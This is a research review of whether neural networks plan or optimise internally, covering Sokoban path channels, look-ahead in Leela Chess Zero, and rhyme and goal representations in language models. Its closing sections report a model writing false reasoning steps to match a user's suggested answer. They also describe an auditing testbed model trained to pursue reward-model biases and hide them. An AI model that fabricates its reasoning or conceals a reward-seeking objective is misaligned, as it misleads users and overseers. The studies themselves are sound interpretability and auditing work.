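Probes can show that the network has a plan, but not how it makes the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the weights. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classified 59 as path channels, which hold future moves and can be read without a probe. For example, a high activation at a square in a "push right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

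Some of these channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves further ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then the second push is transferred to the short-term channel.

A route starts as a few short pieces next to the boxes, pointing away from them, and next to the targets, pointing towards them. Kernels that respond to the image create these pieces by raising the activations there. Other kernels then extend the pieces by about one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. The kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for turns, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.

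These extension kernels contain part of an internal model. The kernel for "push right" shifts the activation one square to the right, exactly as far as a push to the right moves a box. Walls supply another part of the model by producing negative activations, which stop a route from growing through them.

The same kernels also remove bad routes. When a piece of route runs into a wall, the negative activation there spreads back along the piece and weakens it. In one large level, a route growing backwards from the target passed a junction, turned, and hit a wall. The negative activation spread back to the junction, where another branch grew and joined the piece coming from the box. When the researchers made the negative activation at the wall positive, the network drew a route through the wall.

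They repeated this edit in 512 levels, in places where a route had suddenly weakened beside a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also settle competition between routes.

When two routes leave the same square in different directions, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes from a box to its target. Both routes were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

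To turn the winning route into moves, the agent's channels copy the box's route one square behind, where the agent must stand to push the box. They also add a path from the agent to the box. A final set of channels picks the next move from the agent's current square.

### Testing the account

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should do more harm than erasing the memory of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute their activations from the current image. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because the path group is larger, they also tested random sets of 37 path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3 per cent.

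They then edited activations in 10,000 situations to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box and agent channels together worked 88.1 per cent of the time. Editing only the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, and editing only the agent channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time, partly because the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Edits to the channels that pick out the next move worked about 99 per cent of the time, but those channels come just before the output, so this result is weak evidence about planning. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of path channels and extension kernels.

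The researchers also tested the network on boards far larger than any in training. Its last stage only accepts 10 by 10 boards, so they replaced it with a simple readout of the next move. The network still failed on a 40 by 40 board, because activations faded after 10 to 15 squares and the partial routes never met. To counter the fading, the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the path activations by a constant, and the network then solved the level.

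The paper's main text gives this constant as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.2 solved the level and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably correct. Either way, the repair supports the account, because a diagnosis based on the mechanism led to a change that worked. Finding that change took some trial and error, though, as scaling other sets of weights did not work as well.

### Is it an internal optimiser?

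*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. The word *agentic* distinguishes this network from the transformers that fit a line to examples in their input. The Sokoban network plans and carries out long sequences of actions in a game world that those actions change. Whether it meets the 2019 definition depends on whether it compares options and, if so, whether it uses an objective represented inside it to compare them.

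There is good evidence that the network compares options. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They found no simultaneous plans and no representation of a plan's value. A post about the same work, *Pacing Outside the Box*, nevertheless called the network a mesa-optimiser. The later study found alternative routes active at the same time and the connections through which they compete. The network compares directions at a single square rather than adding up a score for each whole route. But activations spread along a route, so the strength of the activation at one square can reflect what lies further on, much as V(s) in the Bellman equation reflects later rewards.

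The network's objective is harder to find. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a Q function, which gives the value of an action in a given situation. Targets produce positive activations, obstacles produce negative ones, and the network generally chooses the route with the stronger activations, which resembles a ranking by value. A Q function for this game should also rank a long route below a short one, because their training deducted 0.1 points for every step. (Guez and colleagues give the deduction as 0.01.) Taufeeque and colleagues found no such penalty in the path activations.

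The network usually picks the shorter route anyway, because it connects first. Suppose, for simplicity, that every route grows by one square from each end in each round of computation. A 7-square route is then complete after four rounds, and a 13-square route after seven. The shorter route suppresses the longer one before it can connect.

The researchers tested this explanation in a level with two routes of these lengths. They started the network with both routes already drawn except for the last two squares of each, which removed the shorter one's head start. The network chose the longer route because its last stretch arrived with stronger activation. When they left three squares undrawn on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter one. The longer route's six extra squares would lower the score by at least 0.6 points, but the network's choice depended on how soon and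 how strongly each route connected.

The preference for short routes therefore appears to be as-if optimisation. An observer who assumed that the network minimises steps would usually predict its route correctly, but that prediction failed when the researchers separated a route's length from the time it took to connect. The test used a single level with an artificial starting state, so it is not conclusive. On very large boards, activations also fade as a route grows, which might favour short routes. The test would mostly miss any such effect, because the researchers drew the routes in advance and so skipped most of that growth.

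The network may still represent the length of its plan in its critic, a component that the coin agent also has. The researchers think the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels, but the network does not use the critic's estimate to choose its moves.

Without the step cost, the remaining requirement is that a route run from a box to a target without hitting anything, which looks more like a condition than a ranking. Some researchers require little of an optimiser. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about earlier work at FAR.AI, describes a network that finds the way between two points in a maze by eliminating dead ends, and calls it "technically a learned optimizer" with a very limited range of goals. Those mazes had only one route between any two points, so the network had nothing to rank. The Sokoban network does more, because it chooses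 between routes that would both work. But some of the factors that decide its choice, such as the advantage of straight lines and a slight bias towards "down" over "right", don't correspond to anything in the reward.

The evidence that this network plans is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has an objective of its own. Someone who counts the strength of a route as an objective can reasonably call the network a mesa-optimiser, and its objective then already differs from the training objective, though harmlessly. A stricter reader would want to see researchers change the objective, as in the switch from length to toll in the map program, but the edits so far have changed the routes or removed the competition between them. Researchers might be able to test this by strengthening the kernels for turns and checking whether the network's preferences change predictably on every level,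 including new ones.

Taufeeque and colleagues also list behaviour they can't yet explain. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The agent also sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another, and then returns to the first, which shortens its walk. Competition between routes for a single box doesn't explain how the network chooses this order, so the network may represent the penalty for each step in a part of the mechanism they have not yet identified.

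## A chess network that looks ahead and sometimes ignores the result

Researchers could inspect all 96 channels of the Sokoban network by hand. The network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, has about 100 million parameters, too many to inspect this way. But Leela's developers trained it to win games, not for research, so it gives some idea of what training produces in practice, although chess rewards looking ahead unusually strongly.

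The complete program combines the network with a search. For any position, one part of the network, the policy head, gives a probability to every legal move, and another, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search then explores possible continuations, one position at a time. At each position on the way, it follows the move with the highest

average value so far + c × probability × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

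where the probability comes from the policy head and c sets how much exploration counts. The search therefore favours moves that have turned out well, and moves that the policy head rates highly but the search has barely tried. In the end the program plays the move with the most visits.

This program is an optimiser by the 2019 definition, but people wrote its search, as they did for Google's catching planner. To find out what the network itself had learned, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and took each move from the policy head after a single pass (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*). A slightly smaller Leela network playing this way was rated above 2600 on the website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

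The policy head learned to predict the share of visits that the search had given to each move in a position, so its training is a case of amortised optimisation. There are two main explanations of how it plays so well. It may have learned a huge collection of rules about patterns on the current board, such as a preference for knight moves that attack two pieces at once. Or it may represent future moves and use them to choose the present one, which Jenner and colleagues call look-ahead.

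### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Most chess positions don't require look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move. They discarded every puzzle that Leela's network failed to solve, and every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent. They also kept only puzzles in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, so that there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

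In one of them, white can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and white's rook then checkmates by moving from d4 to h4. This is the third move, counting each player's turn as one. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move, although nothing needs to happen on h4 yet.

Leela's network is a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test each square separately by activation patching. Jenner and colleagues changed what stood on h6, which is on the same file as h4, so that the network no longer chose the knight move. They picked changes that barely affected the smaller network's output, which suggests that simple rules about patterns would not be enough to detect their importance. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer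 at a time. In early layers, patching h6 did the most damage, as expected, since only that square differed. Patching h4 did the most damage in the middle layers, and patching g6, where the knight lands, did the most in late layers.

The same sequence appeared across the whole set. The researchers measured damage by the fall in the log-odds of the right move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

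Information about the third move then has to reach the first. One attention head in layer 12 often carries it from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. When the researchers set that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero, the log-odds of the right move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero all at once had much less effect.

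The network also seems to use the consequences of the third move when choosing the first. Some of its attention heads each correspond to a type of piece, connecting squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. In longer puzzles, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that would be standing there. This lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

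Finally, a probe given the square where the first move lands could predict from the network's activations where the third would land, with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't computing the answer by itself.

Together these results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles, but the puzzles are unusual. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent in the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker when the two moves landed on different squares, and in those puzzles the single connection mattered less than the rest of its head. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

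### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of first move in most kinds of puzzle. Probes also predicted the seventh move's square, with low accuracy but better than on a random network, so seven moves seem to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

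The effect depended on the pattern of squares. It was strong when the opponent had just captured on the square the player moved to and the player's next move went elsewhere, and weak when the player's next move recaptured on the opponent's square. Cruz found a similar dependence for the third, fifth and seventh moves, and suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different depths. If so, the mechanism is more general than a separate rule for each sequence of moves. It is still less general than a hand-written search, which treats all legal moves alike, because it is sensitive to the pattern of squares.

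Jenner and colleagues had looked for only one line of play in each position. To look for more than one, Cruz found 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. The network split its probability roughly in half between them. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, which is how a system that compares lines would behave.

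A system that never compares the lines would also produce this result. If each line separately adds to the score of its own first move, weakening one line raises the probability of the other's first move, because the probabilities must add up to 1. In puzzles of this kind, the attention head in layer 12 seemed to carry information along each line independently. The experiment is therefore evidence that the network looks ahead along more than one line, but not that it compares them. Cruz also accepts that the results can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

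### Reading a move out of every layer

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that the network solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) asked whether look-ahead could also work in puzzles the network fails. To find out, they needed to see which move each layer favoured.

Their method extends a technique called the logit lens. It removes the contributions of all layers after a chosen point but keeps the later rescaling steps, then passes the result to the ordinary policy head to get move probabilities. The table shows the results for one puzzle in which black can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, and the last column gives the chess rating of a player that always makes the move with the highest probability at that layer.

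| Layer | Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | Queen to c8 (loses) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% | 609 |
| 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% | 997 |
| 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% | 1117 |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% | 1356 |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 1670 |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% | 2268 |

After layer 12, the network ranks the winning capture far above the other moves, but two layers later it ranks a losing queen retreat first. Sandmann and colleagues call such cases forgotten puzzles.

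The middle layers never choose a move in normal play, and the policy head was trained to read only the last layer's activations, so this readout may misrepresent earlier layers. Training a separate readout for each layer to match the final output might avoid this problem, but it would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers were looking for. The results offer some reassurance, since the ratings rise steadily with depth and treating some constant terms differently changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points in any layer.

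A larger problem is that a layer can favour the right move without any look-ahead. In the example, the capture already ranked first after layer 0. Early layers generally favour captures, and the winning move here happens to be one. With 14 earlier layers, some will also favour the right move by luck. Finding the right move in a middle layer is therefore not enough to show that look-ahead produced it.

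### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using nearly the same selection as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to find all the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. The same selection gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so forgetting is not rare. Other Leela networks forget solutions too.

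The three tests for look-ahead gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important in the middle layers, although the effects were somewhat smaller. Probes located the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. In the example above, cutting the single connection in layer 12 reduced the winning move's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. So look-ahead still supported the right move, but too weakly for the network to choose it.

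These results are mostly averages, so the researchers also estimated how often the middle layers need look-ahead to find the solution. They used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and layer 13 still ranked the right move first. Cutting the connection removed the right move from first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, and also cutting a matching connection in a second head raised this to 44.4 per cent. Cutting only the first head's strongest other connection did so in 5.8 per cent. The 29.9 and 44.4 per cent figures are minimum estimates of how often look-ahead is needed, because the information can take other routes. In many of the remaining puzzles, though, the layer might have ranked the right move first simply because it was a capture or a check.

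In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the right move first after the last attention layer, and the final perceptron layer then demoted it. Sandmann and colleagues noticed that the solutions were usually aggressive, with 87.3 per cent involving a sacrifice, whereas the network chose a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of the puzzles. The researchers suspected that the late layers had learned a general bias towards safe play.

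To measure such preferences they used an older chess program, Stockfish 8, which scores features of a position such as the safety of each king and the threats each side faces. For each layer they calculated

Σ (probability of a move) × (score after the move − score before it)

summed over all legal moves. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats, while late layers increasingly favoured moves that reduced the opponent's threats and protected the player's own king.

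They then tested whether this preference was responsible. On 10,000 ordinary positions, they found the direction of change in the activations that most increased the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations of layer 13 in the opposite direction, by the same amount in every puzzle. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. Pushing the activations in random directions had much less effect.

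This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but it doesn't show that the preference suppressed a look-ahead result in 71.7 per cent of them. The solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, so anything that makes the network more aggressive should recover many of them. The same push also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so there was no solution to restore in those cases. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the direction was just a marker for captures, checks and sacrifices. Its link to these moves explained part of its effect, but pushing against concern about threats worked better than that link alone would predict.

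### What training asked for

The network was trained to match the result of a search rather than to solve puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on every forgotten puzzle to check whether it would have favoured a wrong move. On average the search gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the right move. The training objective would therefore have favoured the solution, but positions like these had probably never come up in training. The coin agent also behaved sensibly in its usual levels and went wrong where following its habit no longer met the objective.

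The habit usually helps. A player using layer 13 has a rating about 600 points lower than the full network, and its top-ranked move is wrong in nearly a quarter of the puzzles that the full network solves. In normal use, the search also corrects most of the mistakes. The program found the right move in 53.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles when it could examine only 8 positions, 92.0 per cent with 128 positions, and 99.1 per cent with 2,048.

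Without the search, however, someone who had found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed that it decides the move would have mispredicted the network's move in these puzzles. The network's wrong moves alone might have suggested that it could not look ahead. In Quine's terms, a rule can help to cause behaviour without determining it. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar cases in language models, where a correct answer can be read from a middle layer but does not appear in the output.

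### Look-ahead without a search

In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value head gives a better chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the position after the move the network chose. In the queen puzzle, the chances are 99.8 per cent after the right move and 0.3 per cent after the chosen one. The researchers got these numbers by playing each move and running the network again on the new position, so the numbers are not evidence that the network detected the mistake when it chose its move. In the original position, the value head put black's chance of winning at 1.4 per cent.

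The same gap appears on average across the forgotten puzzles, where the value head estimates the chance of winning at 21.6 per cent before the right move and 75.6 per cent after it. A system that compared the outcomes of its moves and kept the best should value the first position almost as highly as the second. The 21.6 per cent estimate is instead close to 23.0 per cent, the average of the values after every legal move, weighted by the policy head's probabilities. The Bellman equation gives this average as the position's value under the network's policy, which often misses the winning move.

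A programmer could turn the same network into an optimiser by running it on the position after each legal move and playing the move with the best value. Jenner and colleagues note that this method plays better than the policy head alone. But the program that runs the network, rather than the network itself, compares the moves.

The policy head scores every legal move, and the network plays the one with the highest score. That isn't enough to count as search, since a network that sorts photographs also scores every label and picks the highest. In a search, the scores come from evaluating outcomes. When the third move is checkmate, information about it helps raise the score of the first, so the network does part of what a search does. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether it compares several lines of play, and Cruz's experiment leaves that open.

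There is also little evidence that the network uses an objective to rank lines. The push against safe play is the closest anyone has come to changing one, as it shifted the network's choices predictably across thousands of positions. But a habit of avoiding risky-looking moves would respond to the push in the same way, and the scores that the researchers used to find the direction of the push cover only one move ahead. A better test would change what counts as a good result at the end of a line, such as by making the network treat a draw as a win, and check whether its first moves changed to match.

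## Language models: rhymes chosen in advance and a trained-in objective

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, one of these tokens is added to the text, and the model runs again.

Neither this procedure nor the model's training requires it to look more than one token ahead. But the people who wrote its training text often knew where a sentence was going, and a model that worked this out would predict their words better. Attention also lets the model use whatever it computed at earlier tokens. Training may still do little to reward planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, cite earlier work on a possible reason, which is that during training the model always continues from the real text, whatever it predicted. If it fails to foresee "accountant"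 and predicts "a" instead of "an", the text still supplies "an", so the mistake affects only one token.

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether a language model plans ahead. A model that improvises would write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, when there may be none that fits. A model that plans would pick the rhyme first and write towards it. Both can produce a good couplet, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which method it used.

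### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, their employer. They asked for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To see how the model produced its output, the researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of it. The substitute has 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as a particular word. The researchers traced which features activated which others, then tested their explanation by changing activations in the original model.

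At the line break before the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line tended to end in "habit" instead, and the words before it changed too. The "rabbit" features had helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison. Suppressing them at any other token had no effect.

The researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and 70 per cent of the lines ended in the chosen word. With "green" activated after a first line ending in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. So the word selected at the line break shapes the whole line, but the model apparently doesn't keep checking whether that word rhymes. The Sokoban network, by contrast, usually found a better route once researchers stopped imposing a bad one. Perhaps the artificial activation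 was too strong for the language model to recover from.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering several alternatives. Two candidate words were active at once, but the sound of "grab it" could have activated both directly. The experiments don't show that the model compared possible lines ending in each. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, and they say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Outsiders can't repeat the work because Anthropic hasn't published the model's weights.

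### Three studies of open models

In 2026, three groups looked for the same kind of planning in models whose weights anyone can download. Hanna and Ameisen set the strictest definition. They say a model plans a word only if an internal representation of that word causes the model both to write the word later (forward planning) and to prepare for it in what it writes first (backward planning). Successful decoding alone isn't enough for them, because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

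They studied five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" is coming. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated features that favour "an". Switching off such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases the models had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", which the models produce by default.

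Couplets gave a different result. The largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, but mostly by improvising. Near the end of the second line, features that register a line's end made the model attend back to the first line and fetch its final sound. When the researchers swapped the sound features there for those of another rhyme, the larger models ended on the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, which meets the first condition. But the new words before the rhyme set it up no better than the original words had. In a minority of couplets, the researchers found features for a particular coming word, which the model seemed to use to plan a short phrase such as "in the night".

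Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations. To change a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged the activations over 85 lines with each rhyme, subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model.

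To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues take the finished couplet, delete the first line and the last word of the second, and ask the model to complete what remains. In one example, steering changed the end of a line from "every trick" to "sun and rain". Someone who reads only "sun and" may well guess "rain", so those words set up the rhyme. All 23 models completed the line with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

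Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a model stores the coming rhyme and whether it uses the information there. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets from models in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the rhyming word clearly better from the line break than from the first word of the new line. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words.

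They then used activation patching on five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" version into the "fright" version and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of replacing the activations in every layer at one position.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
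|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Patching one layer at a time there had an effect in at most 63 per cent of samples, with a margin of about 15 points either way because there were only five pairs. Around layer 30 of 62, influence shifted from the last word to the line break. Five attention heads accounted for most of this shift.

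### Why the results seem to disagree

Maar and colleagues find planning everywhere, while the other two groups find little of it. Much of the difference comes from where each group intervened. The last word of the first line sets the rhyme, so changing its representation from "sick" to "pain" is much like changing the word in the prompt. A model that improvises by looking back for the sound would switch rhymes too, so a successful intervention at that position can't show whether a model plans or improvises.

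The studies agree about the line break. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B. The Qwen models tend to retrieve the rhyme sound late, which also fits the near-zero result for Qwen in the table.

The definitions don't fully explain the disagreement, because two of the groups both tested backward planning and got different results. The deletion test can detect preparation in the last word or two, as in "sun and". Hanna and Ameisen instead kept the first line in the model's context and continued steering while the model chose its final word. The steering could then supply the new rhyme regardless of the preceding words, which would hide a small amount of preparation. Both results could be right if the model prepares for its rhyme only at the end of the line. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry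 the rhyme did matter mostly near the end.

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to plan further ahead than this, at least in some poems. Size alone can't explain such differences, since Llama-3.1-70B is far larger than Gemma-3-27B but makes no measurable use of the line break. All these models are small or old compared with the leading systems of late 2026, so they may be a poor guide to how far ahead those systems plan.

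### Information that a model carries but does not use

Patching showed that the largest models in two of the three families carry the rhyme at the line break without relying on it. If Ma and Rui had used only probes, they would probably have concluded that the largest models in all three families plan there. The line break may pick up the rhyme information just because the model attends to the word before it. When the model later produces the rhyme, it uses the information at that earlier word.

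A failed intervention can also mislead, since the researchers may have changed the wrong thing. Here the same patch worked at the last word, and at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, so the method was sound. In the other models, the line break might still have a slight influence that the unaltered last word outweighs.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has an internal representation of how uncertain its next token is. Steering this representation across a range of 0.93 nats, a unit of uncertainty, moved the actual uncertainty by only 0.04 nats in chats. As a control, steering a representation of surprise over a comparable range had roughly the full effect.

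*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives weaker evidence of the same kind. A readout of an agent's activations predicted how firmly it had settled on an action. Steering towards a chosen action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. But the researchers knew of no steering direction that works in that model, so the steering method could be the problem.

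### Goals given in the prompt

A model can plan to end a line with "rabbit" without representing what makes one ending better than another, so having a plan is different from having an objective. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for a more general representation, one that specifies what to do but not how to do it.

The researchers gave a Qwen programming model lists of two to four tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. A set of 122 attention heads carried a description of the next task. Three tokens before the model started on the code, the researchers could turn the heads' output into a correct description in words more than 90 per cent of the time. When they copied that output into a program in a different language, the model usually wrote different code that did the same task.

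The model doesn't seem to retain the job by passing it from token to token. Each step would use up a layer, and the description only becomes readable after layer 40 of 64, so it would be lost after about 24 tokens, but it lasted well beyond 30. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the list and comparing it with the code so far. When they changed what a larger set of these heads read in the list, the model switched to the job from the other list about 94 per cent of the time.

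They say that whether this is a goal depends on whether having a goal requires holding on to a single state. For the 2019 definition of an optimiser, it matters more that the heads specify the next job without ranking outcomes. The job also comes from the prompt, so the experiment provides no evidence about objectives that training might have produced.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by telling it to reach a square in a small maze. Some mazes contained a key but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. The Keys and Chests agent also collected keys it couldn't use, but its training had made keys valuable. Nobody trained GPT-OSS-20B on these mazes, so its tendency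 to go after keys may come from how people write about them.

Probes recovered a rough map from the model's activations, including the positions of the model and the goal, along with several of the model's upcoming moves. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activations contained less information about the map and more about the next move. The probes don't show which of this information the model used to choose its moves.

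### Written-out reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and in that text they can list several options, work out where each would lead and choose the best. The network and its text together could meet the 2019 definition, but the text doesn't establish how the network chose the words. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required it to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by five, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model can't calculate that cosine. It internally divided 4 by 5, then wrote 0.8 as if that were the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the working changed to match. The written steps were false, although the network was working backwards from a target. For the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) raises the same doubt about a model's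 decision to use a tool, since the visible reasoning may justify a choice that the network has already made.

### A trained-in objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a hidden objective into a language model as a test case for auditing. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. According to the summary by Lindsey and colleagues, the training text described a fictional study of reward models' biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and poems followed by an extra verse about the poem. Further training taught the model to act on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

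The model also began to act on biases from the study that this further training had left out, such as the one about extra verses. It also became more likely to act on new biases that appeared only in the prompt. A set of separate habits wouldn't explain this. The result with new biases resembles the switch from length to toll in the map program. However, a model that had merely become more likely to follow any stated preference would behave the same way.

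This evidence is about behaviour, so the objective could still be something that observers only infer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore looked inside the model and found a feature that corresponds to the biases in the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversation format. They also found several related features and tested whether the whole group affects what the model writes.

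| Response | Before suppressing the features | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starts an extra verse after a poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| Mentions calling the emergency services, when asked about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Urges the user to vote, when asked about law schools | 56% | 0% |

Training had rewarded the model only for advising people to vote. The model therefore represents the biases and uses that representation, including to produce responses it had not been rewarded for.

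Some of the model's behaviour is still habitual. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features for recipes in general contributed most to this answer, which suggests that training had also taught the model directly to mention chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

None of this shows that the model estimates how a reward model would score several answers and then picks the one with the highest estimated score. It might only connect each bias with a matching response. Researchers could test this by describing two new biases that conflict and stating how strong each is. A model that ranks its answers by their likely score should follow the stronger bias, and switch when the stated strengths are reversed.

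The researchers also knew which objective to look for. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss an objective in a model that nobody had deliberately trained to have one, and that finding nothing would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.
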